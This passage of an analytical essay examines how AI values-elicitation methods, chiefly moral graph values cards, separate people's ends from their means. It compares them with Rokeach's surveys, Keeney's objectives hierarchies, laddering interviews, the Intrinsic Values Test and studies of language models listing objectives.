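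Edelman could reply that all her reasons depend on one state of the world, in which she has money, and that instrumental reasons point to a single state. But the benefits of honesty also depend on a single state, in which friends know what one really thinks. So counting reasons will not help an interviewer who doesn't already know which of these states is only a means.

Edelman and colleagues explicitly exclude acquiring wealth, and so does *Check List for Values Cards*, which designers can use when they write cards by hand. One item on the list specifies "broad benefits" and excludes "making money," although few things have broader benefits than money. Excluding money is right in this woman's case, but a search for diffuse reasons would not exclude it.

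The same difficulty affects some explanations of where values come from. Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Improvements for Two Things Oft*, a set of working notes, imagines a robot that finds it useful to attend to balance, first in walking and then in building ladders. The notes describe this as not far from discovering a value like honesty. Edelman and colleagues mention a similar idea from the philosopher David Velleman, that people come to recognise something as a value when it remains beneficial from many standpoints. This may well explain how people came to care about honesty, but something that is useful almost everywhere may still have only instrumental value.

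The question can also miss things people value as ends. Someone who goes to hear a Bach cantata may give only one reason, that it is beautiful. An interviewer who expects many reasons is looking for almost the opposite of what marked final value in the chain from groceries to the end of hunger, where it appeared when the reasons ran out.

### Taking the benefits away

The question about removing the benefits comes closest to testing for final value, and Glaucon used much the same method when he imagined the just man without his rewards. But Edelman's examples mix two ways of removing a benefit. The driver imagines that she would crash even if she watched the road, so she loses the benefit of watching it. The honest friend imagines getting the same closeness by magic, so she has the benefit whether or not she is honest.

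The difference matters when a person values something for its own sake, but only on condition that it is useful. For example, a nurse may give the wording and order of patients' records more attention than any doctor would notice, and think of this as part of nursing well. If she learned that the hospital shredded the records unread, she would stop, spend the time with her patients and feel better off. By Edelman's test, her policy is instrumental. Yet she may value the records as the cook values her enamelled pan, which she prizes for itself as long as it can fry. Helping patients is a condition of the value she sees in the records, but it need not be the only source of that value.

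A better version of the question would ask what the person would do if the benefit were guaranteed rather than removed. Suppose that doctors still rely on the nurse's records, but a second system would catch any mistake before it did harm. If she still takes as much trouble, she doesn't value her care merely as a way of protecting patients. This version also works for the driver, who could stop watching the road in a car that couldn't crash. And it shows that the job-seeker doesn't value money for its own sake, since she would ignore salaries if she could have everything she wanted free.

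Even so, an interviewer can secure only benefits that someone has already thought of. Edelman expects people with constitutive policies to feel that they have only begun to discover the advantages. So a person who would carry on without the three benefits she named may still be counting on another that she hasn't yet identified.

A "yes" also doesn't show whether the person is right to value the thing as an end. A miser who was promised everything that money can buy might still go on saving. His "yes" would correctly show that he values money as an end, even though money is good only as a means.

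### Handing the task to a clone

The clone question separates activities people want to do from results they want to have. Korsgaard's example of the two walkers shows the difference. A man with an errand at the bank could send a clone, but a clone could not enjoy his evening walk for him.

Results can be ends too. A father whose daughter has appendicitis wants her to recover for her own sake. He would gladly leave the operation to a surgeon, or to a machine that did it better. His willingness to hand over the work shows that his own part in her recovery is only a means, but her recovery can still be an end.

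Edelman could reply that the question is meant for attentional policies, not for ends. The father's policy of checking the wound for infection is instrumental, but he might refuse to let a clone sit with his daughter at night. That is a fair defence of the sorting, but the resulting record is strange because it includes his sitting with her and omits her recovery. Suppose he asked an AI system to help him choose between a nearby hospital where he could stay overnight and a distant one with better surgeons. If the system had only this record, it could take into account his wish to keep her company but not her recovery, which is what he wants most.

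Pleasure is another end that the interview questions can exclude. Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Two Things Oft Called Values*, an early draft of the same ideas, treats what people do just "to get good sensations" as instrumental, so its definition excludes it. A hedonist thinks pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake. If she lived by this view, an interviewer might classify everything she attended to as instrumental and conclude that she had no values.

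The clone question can also fail to rule out something a person values only as a means. A man who dislikes running but does it for his heart would gain nothing by sending a clone, because only his own running helps his heart. To learn that he values running only as a means, the interviewer would have to ask whether he would rather take a pill with the same effect. Edelman allows for this by asking whether the person would like to automate the result in some other way.

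This question also conflicts somewhat with the purpose of a values card. A person shows that a policy is constitutive by wanting to follow it herself, but the card then gives the policy to ChatGPT. For example, a woman may want to notice for herself when a friend needs comfort, rather than have a chatbot notice for her. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they say that the best values for a language model may differ from those for a person, for example in therapy.

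### Attention, and what a life needs

People often monitor a result because it matters to them as an end. A teacher explaining fractions may love teaching for its own sake and still keep looking up to see whether her pupils are following, since nobody can teach well without caring whether people understand. Her attention is split between the explanation and its result, and under Edelman's sign, this counts against her valuing teaching for its own sake.

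The focus on attention also leaves out what people do without thinking. Values-Based Data Science & Design describes Carla, who is so used to being vulnerable with her friends that she never has to think about it. The draft accepts that her vulnerability is important but does not count it as one of her attentional policies. It argues that other people still have to work at being vulnerable, so the value will turn up if interviewers talk to enough of them. That seems a good answer for a moral graph built from hundreds of interviews, but it would not help a chatbot that had only Carla's card.

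Asking whether life would be worse without attending to something has a simpler fault, because the answer can be yes even when attending to it is only instrumentally valuable. A driver who never watched the road, for example, would have a worse life. The question works for the price of breakfast only if the shopper imagines that she could afford to forget about prices. She then already has the benefit that attending to them would bring, as in the improved version of the nurse's question.

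### The wording and the procedure

According to Klingefjord and colleagues, a value concerns something that a person finds "intrinsically beautiful, good, or true". They can hardly mean "intrinsically" in the strict sense, at least for truth, because whether a sentence is true can depend on things outside it. For example, one copy of the sentence "It is raining" can be true and an exact duplicate false if they were written in different weather.

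The procedure does not test for intrinsic value either. Suppose a participant values her village's midsummer fair, which her family has helped to run for a century. If she tells the interviewer she would still go even if the village hall got its money some other way, that is evidence that she values the fair as an end. To find out whether its value rests on intrinsic properties, the interviewer would have to ask a different kind of question, such as whether an exact copy staged by actors in another county would be just as good. None of Edelman's questions asks this kind of thing, and neither does the chatbot in the interview that Klingefjord and colleagues print.

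Fortunately, the method doesn't require intrinsic value. If it did, it would exclude the fair, loyalty to an old friend and keeping promises, since each matters partly because of a history or a relationship. It would probably also exclude "Religious Adherence", because the participant cares about following God's teaching, and she could not do that in an outwardly identical life without God.

The interview is also about what people value, not what is valuable. *Our Tech*, a description of the values card format, says that people can use it to "recognize the values they have". The miser could recognise his own values this way. Other people judge values only later, when participants decide which of two is wiser. They may then reject something that someone sincerely values, but nobody asks them where its value comes from.

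### Being part of a good life

A constitutive judgement, as Edelman defines it, is about parts and wholes rather than causes and effects. If a person makes such a judgement about a policy, she doesn't regard it merely as something that brings about a good life. But it doesn't follow that she values it for its own sake:

1. A policy is constitutive for someone if she regards attending in this way as part of living well.
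2. Something can be good as part of a good whole without being good for its own sake.
3. So a policy can be constitutive for someone who doesn't value it for its own sake.

A bass in a choir holds one long, low note beneath the melody. He listens for the slightest wavering, because the piece would be poorer without a steady drone. He thinks that singing well with others is part of living well, but he would never hum the note alone at home. The note's value to him is contributory, because the note is part of the performance and not a cause of it. Its value is also extrinsic, because it depends on what the other singers are doing.

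Values-Based Data Science & Design conflates the two ideas. According to the notes, someone who has come to value honesty believes both that it constitutes a good life and that it is "its own reward", whatever the outcome. Both may well be true of honesty, but the drone is part of something good without being its own reward.

The suggested questions also don't always separate parts from causes. Edelman proposes asking whether one thing would be impossible, or a lesser thing, without another. A dinner party would be impossible without a trip to the shops, but the trip isn't part of the party. *Check List for Values Cards* deals with this by excluding attention that is only preparation for a meaningful experience.

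Edelman and colleagues also use "constitutive" for social practices. By convention, clapping is how an audience expresses its appreciation, not a cause of that expression. Yet a constitutive practice can be as replaceable as any tool. People needn't care about clapping in itself, and Deaf audiences often wave their hands instead.

The filter probably does little harm by letting in contributory value. A chatbot that helps the bass practise should take into account that he listens for the drone, whether or not he values the drone for its own sake. But a values card does not record whether a policy that passes the filter has final value for the person or only contributory value.

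### Consequences and effectiveness

Two results from the first trial raise the question of whether means reappear after the filter removes them. One is the doubtful line on the "Religious Adherence" card about the consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs, which may reflect a fear of punishment.

The interview printed by Klingefjord and colleagues suggests how the line got there. Speaking of when she thought she was pregnant, the participant regretted that she "did not fully consider the full outcome" of her actions. The chatbot restated this as a habit of reflecting on the outcomes of her actions. On the card, it became attention to the consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs, although she had never mentioned any such consequences.

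The Meaning Alignment Institute warned of this kind of problem in 2023, saying that the chatbot might "lead the witness" by offering people cards that did not represent their true position. The participant replied "Yes exactly" when she saw the card, but people often accept a summary that is mostly right, so her approval is weak evidence that any single line is accurate.

The graph may correct some of this. In the part on religion, the leading value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Klingefjord and colleagues say that under this value ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Participants could therefore move away from a card with a doubtful line, but they were judging whole values, not whether any one line described a means.

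The arrow from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" is a harder case because the reason for it seems instrumental. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that both values point towards the same fundamental good, such as a sense of achievement, and that curiosity "gets at this shared good more effectively". No arrow connects curiosity with a third value, a healthy family environment. Moving from one to the other would mean deciding that a different good mattered, which the paper calls a "shift in focus" rather than a gain in wisdom.

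To write each story, GPT-4 must first identify the "shared meaningful thing" that the two values are really about, and then explain what this clarifies about the old value. In this story, the shared good is achievement. If the parent valued discipline only for the sake of achievement, the filter should have removed it at the start. But if the parent valued discipline for its own sake, giving it up was a loss even if the child achieved more, and the story leaves that loss out.

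If a third value served achievement better still, the same reasoning would favour replacing curiosity with it, and the first two values would have mattered only as means to achievement.

### The best reply

The designers of the method can reply that it never needed a sharp distinction between ends and means. Values-Based Data Science & Design describes someone who is honest with a friend on Monday to clear the air. He notices many other benefits, and by Tuesday he can hardly imagine a good life without honesty between friends. The draft says that honesty had a focused purpose on Monday, and that by Tuesday its benefits were diffuse and he had stopped keeping track of them. It rejects the description that honesty had instrumental value for him on Monday and intrinsic value on Tuesday, citing doubt that the two kinds of value "can be systematically separated".

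On this view, the filter should pick out policies that people follow without checking for one particular result. The parent may believe that curiosity helps children to achieve things, and might reconsider if it plainly didn't. But a parent who stops to answer a question about the stars is not usually measuring achievement. So the explanation of why curiosity is worth encouraging is separate from the parent's purpose in encouraging it.

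The designers can add that the shared good need not be a further result. In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute described the better of two values as the "more comprehensive" one, which may contain the other. If curiosity contains whatever was worthwhile in discipline, the parent has improved a rough idea of a good upbringing, not just replaced one means with another.

This reply works well for values that balance others. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone torn between honesty and tact who comes to see both as ways of respecting the person she is talking to. She uses respect to decide when each should come first, but she doesn't treat honesty as a means of producing respect.

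The reply fits the story about discipline less well. In the final version of that story, curiosity is a more pleasant and sustainable route to achievement, which is a causal claim. GPT-4 wrote the wording, and Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway participants. A simple check would be to ask participants whether a child who achieved just as much without discipline would have missed anything worth having. Those who said yes would be treating discipline as more than a means, and the story would need to show how curiosity makes up for the loss.

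Checking whether a person keeps track of a benefit also doesn't solve the problem of money. A person can save for thirty years without keeping track of any particular thing the savings are for. To exclude her concern with money, the interviewer still has to ask whether she would care about money if everything it could buy were already secure.

### What "merely" leaves open

The method therefore needs the distinction between final and instrumental value, applied to what people value. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value is not useful here because it would exclude friendships and traditions as well as opening hours. The most useful question is whether a person would still attend to something if its benefits were guaranteed without it. For results such as the daughter's recovery, the interviewer also has to ask what the person wants for its own sake.

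Something valued mainly as a means can still count as not "merely" instrumental. Suppose a shop manager is punctual mainly because customers are waiting, and slightly because she thinks lateness is rude to her staff. If someone else could always open the shop, she would still make some effort to be on time, so her punctuality is not merely instrumental. The same is true of a colleague who cares only about the rudeness, so both could end up with the same card.

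If the shop introduced flexible hours, the manager would relax a good deal, but her colleague would hardly relax at all. A chatbot that used the same card to advise them both would be wrong about at least one of them. To tell them apart, an interviewer would have to ask each of them how hard they would try to be on time when no customers were waiting.

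## Other elicitation methods that separate ends from means

Psychologists, decision analysts and market researchers tried to separate people's ends from their means long before chatbots were used for this. Some ask people to rank a list of values. Others repeatedly ask why a person wants something, or ask whether she would still want it if it led to nothing else.

### Rokeach's two lists

In 1973 the American psychologist Milton Rokeach presented a survey of 36 values in two lists of 18. A teaching version, *Rokeach Values Survey*, reproduces both lists. The "terminal" values are end states, such as freedom, family security and a world at peace. The "instrumental" values are ways of behaving, such as being honest, helpful, polite or logical. The encyclopedia article *Values Theory and Research* describes the standard procedure, in which people rank each list separately by how important the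 values are to them as guiding principles.

Rokeach had therefore decided which values were instrumental before anyone took the survey. A woman who ranks "honest" first may care about honesty because customers trust honest traders, or because she thinks it matters even when nobody would find out, but her answer is the same either way. The lists separate states from conduct, and people can value either as an end or as a means. The terminal list, for example, includes national security, which Rokeach glossed as "protection from attack", and many people presumably want that mainly so they can get on with their lives.

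Shalom Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, tested whether Rokeach's division between terminal and instrumental values appeared in people's answers. His survey asked 25,863 people in 44 countries to rate the importance of 56 values, with 30 terminal values phrased as nouns and 26 instrumental values phrased as adjectives. For each of 97 samples, he mapped the values so that those people rated in similar ways lay close together. If terminal and instrumental values were different in kind, they should have occupied different parts of the map. Instead, values with similar motives lay near each other. For example, "broad-minded" was usually in the same region as "equality".

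Schwartz also reports a 1989 study in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 89 values, including 16 that appeared as both nouns and adjectives, as "honesty" and "honest" might. The teachers gave the two forms almost the same ratings. Schwartz concluded that the distinction between ends and means was of doubtful use in empirical work, and he defined values simply as goals.

This is good evidence against sorting values by their grammar. It doesn't show that people can't tell their ends from their means, because nobody asked the teachers why they valued honesty. Rokeach's lists may still measure something, since *A functional approach to instrumental and terminal values* found that people who favoured the instrumental values tended to notice how useful a product was and to judge it piece by piece, while those who favoured the terminal values cared more about what it symbolised. But "capable" and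 "logical" are on the instrumental list, so the people who favoured that list may just have been more practical.

### Keeney's objectives

Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, sorts objectives by asking people for their reasons. His *Value-Focused Thinking* defines a fundamental objective as one that is important in itself, and a means objective as one that matters only because it helps to achieve a fundamental one. The decision-maker first lists everything she hopes to achieve, then tries to double the list. She rewrites each item as a verb and an object, such as "avoid pollution of the aquifer", and asks why she cares about it.

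*Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four questions from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly that help separate ends from means. "Why is that important?" leads from means to ends, and "How can this objective be achieved?" leads from ends to means. "What do you mean by that?" leads from a whole to its parts, and "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" leads from a part to its whole. Analysts who use all four can avoid mistaking a part of an objective for a means to it. Edelman's questions for sorting attentional policies don't always prevent that mistake.

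Keeney's example is an oil pipeline. Part of his network looks like this:

| Objective | Why is that important? | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Follow safety procedures | It helps to ensure good construction | Means |
| Ensure good construction | It prevents accidents | Means |
| Minimise accidents | It saves lives, protects the environment and keeps the pipeline running | Means |
| Keep the pipeline running | It lowers repair costs and raises revenue | Means |
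| Minimise loss of life | No further reason needed | Fundamental |
| Avoid environmental damage | No further reason needed | Fundamental |
| Minimise repair costs and maximise revenue | No further reason needed | Fundamental |

Keeney wants decision-makers to compare their options only on the fundamental objectives, because scoring the means as well would count the same benefit twice. Suppose a company gives two building plans scores out of ten for protecting lives and for low cost, weighted equally. The careful plan gets 8 and 4, a total of 12, and the cheap plan gets 6 and 7, a total of 13. An analyst then adds a score for preventing accidents, which matters here only because accidents kill people. The careful plan gets 8 again and the cheap one 6, so the careful plan now wins by 20 to 19, even though it saves no more lives than before. If the company thinks lives should count for more,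 it should openly give them more weight.

The last row of the network shows how "fundamental" differs from "final". Few people want revenue for its own sake, yet Keeney counts it as fundamental because the pipeline's managers don't have to decide what the shareholders will do with their dividends. According to a summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, an end in one decision is a means in another. Defining ends relative to a decision works well for choosing a pipeline, but a lasting record of what someone values has to go beyond the ends of a single decision.

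Sorting also can't help with aims nobody has mentioned. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found that people leave out nearly half the objectives they later recognise as relevant. According to Keeney, the missing objectives are about as important to people as the ones they list.

### Laddering interviews

Laddering also relies on "why" questions. It began in personality psychology, and market researchers adopted it to find out what customers want from a product. The interviewer starts with a feature of the product and keeps asking why it matters. The answers form a chain from the feature to its consequences and then to a value. In one example, someone likes a form that fills in default answers because it saves her from typing the same details again, which makes her happy.

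Trained interviewers are scarce, so Rietz and Maedche, in *LadderBot*, describe a chatbot that interviews people about software. LadderBot asks the user for the three features she uses most and builds a chain from each. To avoid repeating "why?", it picks at random from four other kinds of question:

- What problems could the feature cause?
- What would you use if you couldn't have it, and why?
- Has your view of it changed over the past few years?
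- Could you explain your last answer in more detail?

The second of these is the most useful for telling ends from means, because a user who would happily switch to another app probably values the first one only for what it does. But LadderBot can't recognise when a user has reached a final value. The user has to type "stop", which she may do because she has reached something she wants for its own sake, or because she is bored. Rietz and Maedche planned to compare the chatbot with a questionnaire in a study of about 200 students.

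Human interviewers have a similar difficulty. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a plan for a study using laddering, gives the example of a programmer who won't let AI review code. Asked why, he might say that he would understand the code less well and, asked why again, that his professional integrity matters to him. The interviewer stops when he has no further reason to give, but the plan notes that this last answer is sometimes better described as a goal than as a value.

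Researchers can combine many people's chains to see which answers tend to come last. The usual measure, abstractness, compares the links that lead to an answer with the links that lead on from it:

Abstractness = links in ÷ (links in + links out)

If "saving time" has 12 links in and 18 links out, its abstractness is 12/30, or 0.4. If "happiness" has 20 links in and none out, its abstractness is 1. This measures the degree to which people treat something as an end, but it underrates goods that people want both as ends and as means. Nearly everyone can say what eyesight is useful for, so it would get a low score even if they also valued it for its own sake.

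Asking why someone values a thing can show that it is useful, but people can easily conclude from this that it is only useful. Clearer Thinking's *Your intrinsic values* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of Jordan, a violinist who plays to express emotions, expresses them to feel a deeper connection with himself, and wants that connection because it brings happiness and inner peace. In these answers, only happiness and inner peace appear as ends. But Jordan might still want to play if a pill gave him the same happiness and peace, and his answers would not show this.

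People may also invent a use for something they simply enjoy. Greenberg (2018), in *Intrinsic Values*, has heard people say they do fun things to avoid burning out. He doubts that this is usually the real reason, and suspects they are trying to fit everything they care about into the one or two values their friends approve of. An interviewer who took the answer at face value would record fun as a means to work.

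Language models have begun to conduct laddering interviews. In *LadderTeam* (2026), one model questions a person about a sketch of new software while a second silently assesses each question and answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alternate roles so that the same model isn't always the judge. The interview starts from a vague reaction such as "Something feels off". A human picks the phrase to explore, and the interviewing model offers four possible meanings before it begins the ladder. The aim is to give designers comments specific enough to act on, so an interview could succeed without discovering anything the person wants for its own sake.

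### The Intrinsic Values Test

Spencer Greenberg's organization Clearer Thinking offers an Intrinsic Values Test, in which people consider whether they would still value something if they got nothing else from it. Clearer Thinking's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018) reports the study behind the test. Participants sorted 60 statements into things they didn't value, things they valued but not intrinsically, and things they valued intrinsically. One of the most popular statements was "That I myself feel happy", which 77% said they valued intrinsically.

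Despite its name, the test is about final value, since its statements include "That I have children" and "That people trust me", which both describe relations to other people.

The study gives a rough measure of how well people understand the distinction. After a short introduction, participants answered three quiz questions and defined intrinsic value in their own words. Greenberg kept only those who got at least two questions right and gave a suitable definition, which removed about 30% of the data and left 215 people. The failure rate was higher among people outside effective altruism, a movement whose members may already have known the idea.

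That is a high failure rate for people who had just read an explanation. The true rate of mistakes is probably higher, since someone can know that a hammer is only a means and still misjudge why she wants to be trusted. Clearer Thinking warns that the answers are only correlated with what people really value intrinsically.

Greenberg gives an example of such a mistake. A man imagines owning a huge pile of gold coins that he can't spend, finds that he still wants it, and concludes that he values gold for its own sake. But he has overlooked another use for the coins, since he still assumes he could melt them down and make a statue of himself.

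Greenberg's question also removes the benefits instead of guaranteeing them. To show that money isn't an intrinsic value, he imagines inflation so severe that money buys nothing. This test works for money but, like Edelman's question about removing the benefits, it would wrongly classify Korsgaard's enamelled pan as a mere means.

Greenberg also suggests a less reliable check. He says people who love watching kittens play with yarn probably don't value it intrinsically, since they wouldn't want to fill the universe with such kittens. This assumes that we want more of whatever we value for its own sake, but parents can value a daughter for her own sake without wanting more daughters.

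The Intrinsic Values Test can record some ends that moral graph elicitation leaves out. In *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast conversation with Joe Edelman, Greenberg gives the example of a long life, which some people value for its own sake and others don't. Edelman replies that this doesn't seem like a difference in values as he uses the word, because he looks for a choice that the person would experience as meaningful. A father's wish for his daughter to recover could likewise pass Greenberg's test, even though his policy of checking her wound fails Edelman's test.

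Edelman also tells Greenberg that the line between instrumental and intrinsic value is "a bit of a spectrum", and he puts having a spouse somewhere in the middle. He says people value a set of ways of relating to someone, and that a life partner is realistically the best way to have them all. But if a spouse matters only because there is no practical substitute, the spouse is still a means. Most people who love their spouses would say they care about the person as well as the ways of relating.

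### Language models that list objectives

In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert (2025) tested whether a language model can follow Keeney's distinction. They chose six published papers in which experienced analysts had worked out the objectives for decisions ranging from evacuating buildings to developing drugs. For each decision, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini two prompts. In the first, they only asked for a set of objectives. In the second, they also described a good set and told the model to include fundamental objectives and leave out means.

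The model usually listed 20 objectives, many of which were means. For automated driving, for example, it proposed minimising response time, which matters because it keeps people safe. Simon and Siebert rated each set from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the ratings. The median rating was 6.25 for being understandable, 3 for avoiding redundancy and 2.75 for being decomposable. A set is decomposable if an analyst can assess each objective separately and add up the results. Simon and Siebert attribute many of the low scores to means objectives.

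The detailed prompt, which told the model to leave out means, made little difference. Of 54 scores, 15 improved, ten of them by only half a point, and six got worse. Cliff's delta was 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that neither group of scores tends to be higher.

Combining two other techniques worked better. For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert gave the model a list of ways to think of objectives, and also criticised its first attempt and asked for a revision. With both techniques, the model produced only six objectives for each decision. The score for avoiding redundancy rose from 2 to 5 for cybersecurity and from 2.5 to 5 for drug development, largely because the model had dropped several means objectives. Cliff's delta was 0.386 compared with the detailed prompt alone. Some of the improvement was due to Simon and Siebert's criticism, which a beginner couldn't have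 written.

These scores measure the sorting of ends from means only indirectly. Simon and Siebert did not report how many of the model's objectives were means, and a list can be redundant for other reasons. They also counted an objective as a means if it mattered "only or primarily" for its effects on other objectives. With "primarily" included, the definition covers things people value partly for themselves, such as the shop manager's punctuality.

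The results may also be a poor guide to current models, since GPT-4o Mini was a small model and far more capable ones have appeared since. The results also don't show that the model did worse than ordinary people would. When Keeney saw its two lists for evacuating buildings, he said both were "better than most individuals could create", although he wouldn't use either for a serious analysis.

A more direct test would give models and people the same objectives, with the decision-maker's reasons for each, and count how often each group mistook a means for an end or an end for a means. The test should count the two errors separately, because a model that called everything a means would never mistake a means for an end.

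### Keeping the means

Some methods of collecting values for AI systems don't require people to separate ends from means. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on statements about how an AI system should behave and to add their own. Anthropic then trained a model on principles drawn from the statements with wide support. A vote records whether someone agrees with a statement but not why, so a participant could support "The AI should be fun" because she values fun or because she thinks people learn more when they enjoy themselves.

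The Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit infers people's values from ordinary conversation. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people message a chatbot for a month, then interviewed each for two hours about what a language model had inferred from the chats. The model produced a graph of topics, such as "work life balance" and "personal fears", showing how the person felt about each and which part of life it belonged to. It also predicted the person's answers to a questionnaire on 19 values from Schwartz's theory. Its predictions matched people's own answers moderately well, but tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

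The feelings on the graph and the scores on the questionnaire do not show whether someone wants a thing as an end. Yun and colleagues distinguish values from beliefs and preferences, but they take their definition of values from Schwartz, who had dropped the distinction between terminal and instrumental values. In his 1994 scheme, wealth is an example of valuing power, so a mother who wants money only to pay for her children's education might seem to care about power.

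Keeping instrumental aims in a record makes it more useful for giving advice. Suppose a town council asks residents how its new AI assistant should behave, and many say it should answer within a minute because they contact the council during short breaks at work. Quick answers are only a means, but a developer who never heard about the breaks would build a worse assistant. Keeping such aims also avoids the risk that a faulty filter will remove something people value for its own sake.

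The council will run into problems if it treats every popular statement as a value. Residents may ask for short answers and fewer forms as well as a one-minute limit, all of which would save them time. If the council gives each statement equal weight, it counts saving time three times and accuracy only once. Residents who disagree about whether short answers save time will seem to have different values, when they disagree only about a fact. And if the assistant later starts sending answers by text message, so that nobody has to wait, it may still rush to meet the one-minute limit even though the limit no longer helps anyone.

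Recording what each means is for, as laddering and Keeney's networks do, could avoid these problems without leaving the means out. The council could note that residents want quick answers to save time, and drop the limit once it stopped saving any. Such a record could also show that a mother looks after her health for her children's sake, which a values card can't. It would need a separate mark for anything she would want even if its benefits were secure. Interviews would take longer, and people would still have to judge which of their aims are ends in themselves.
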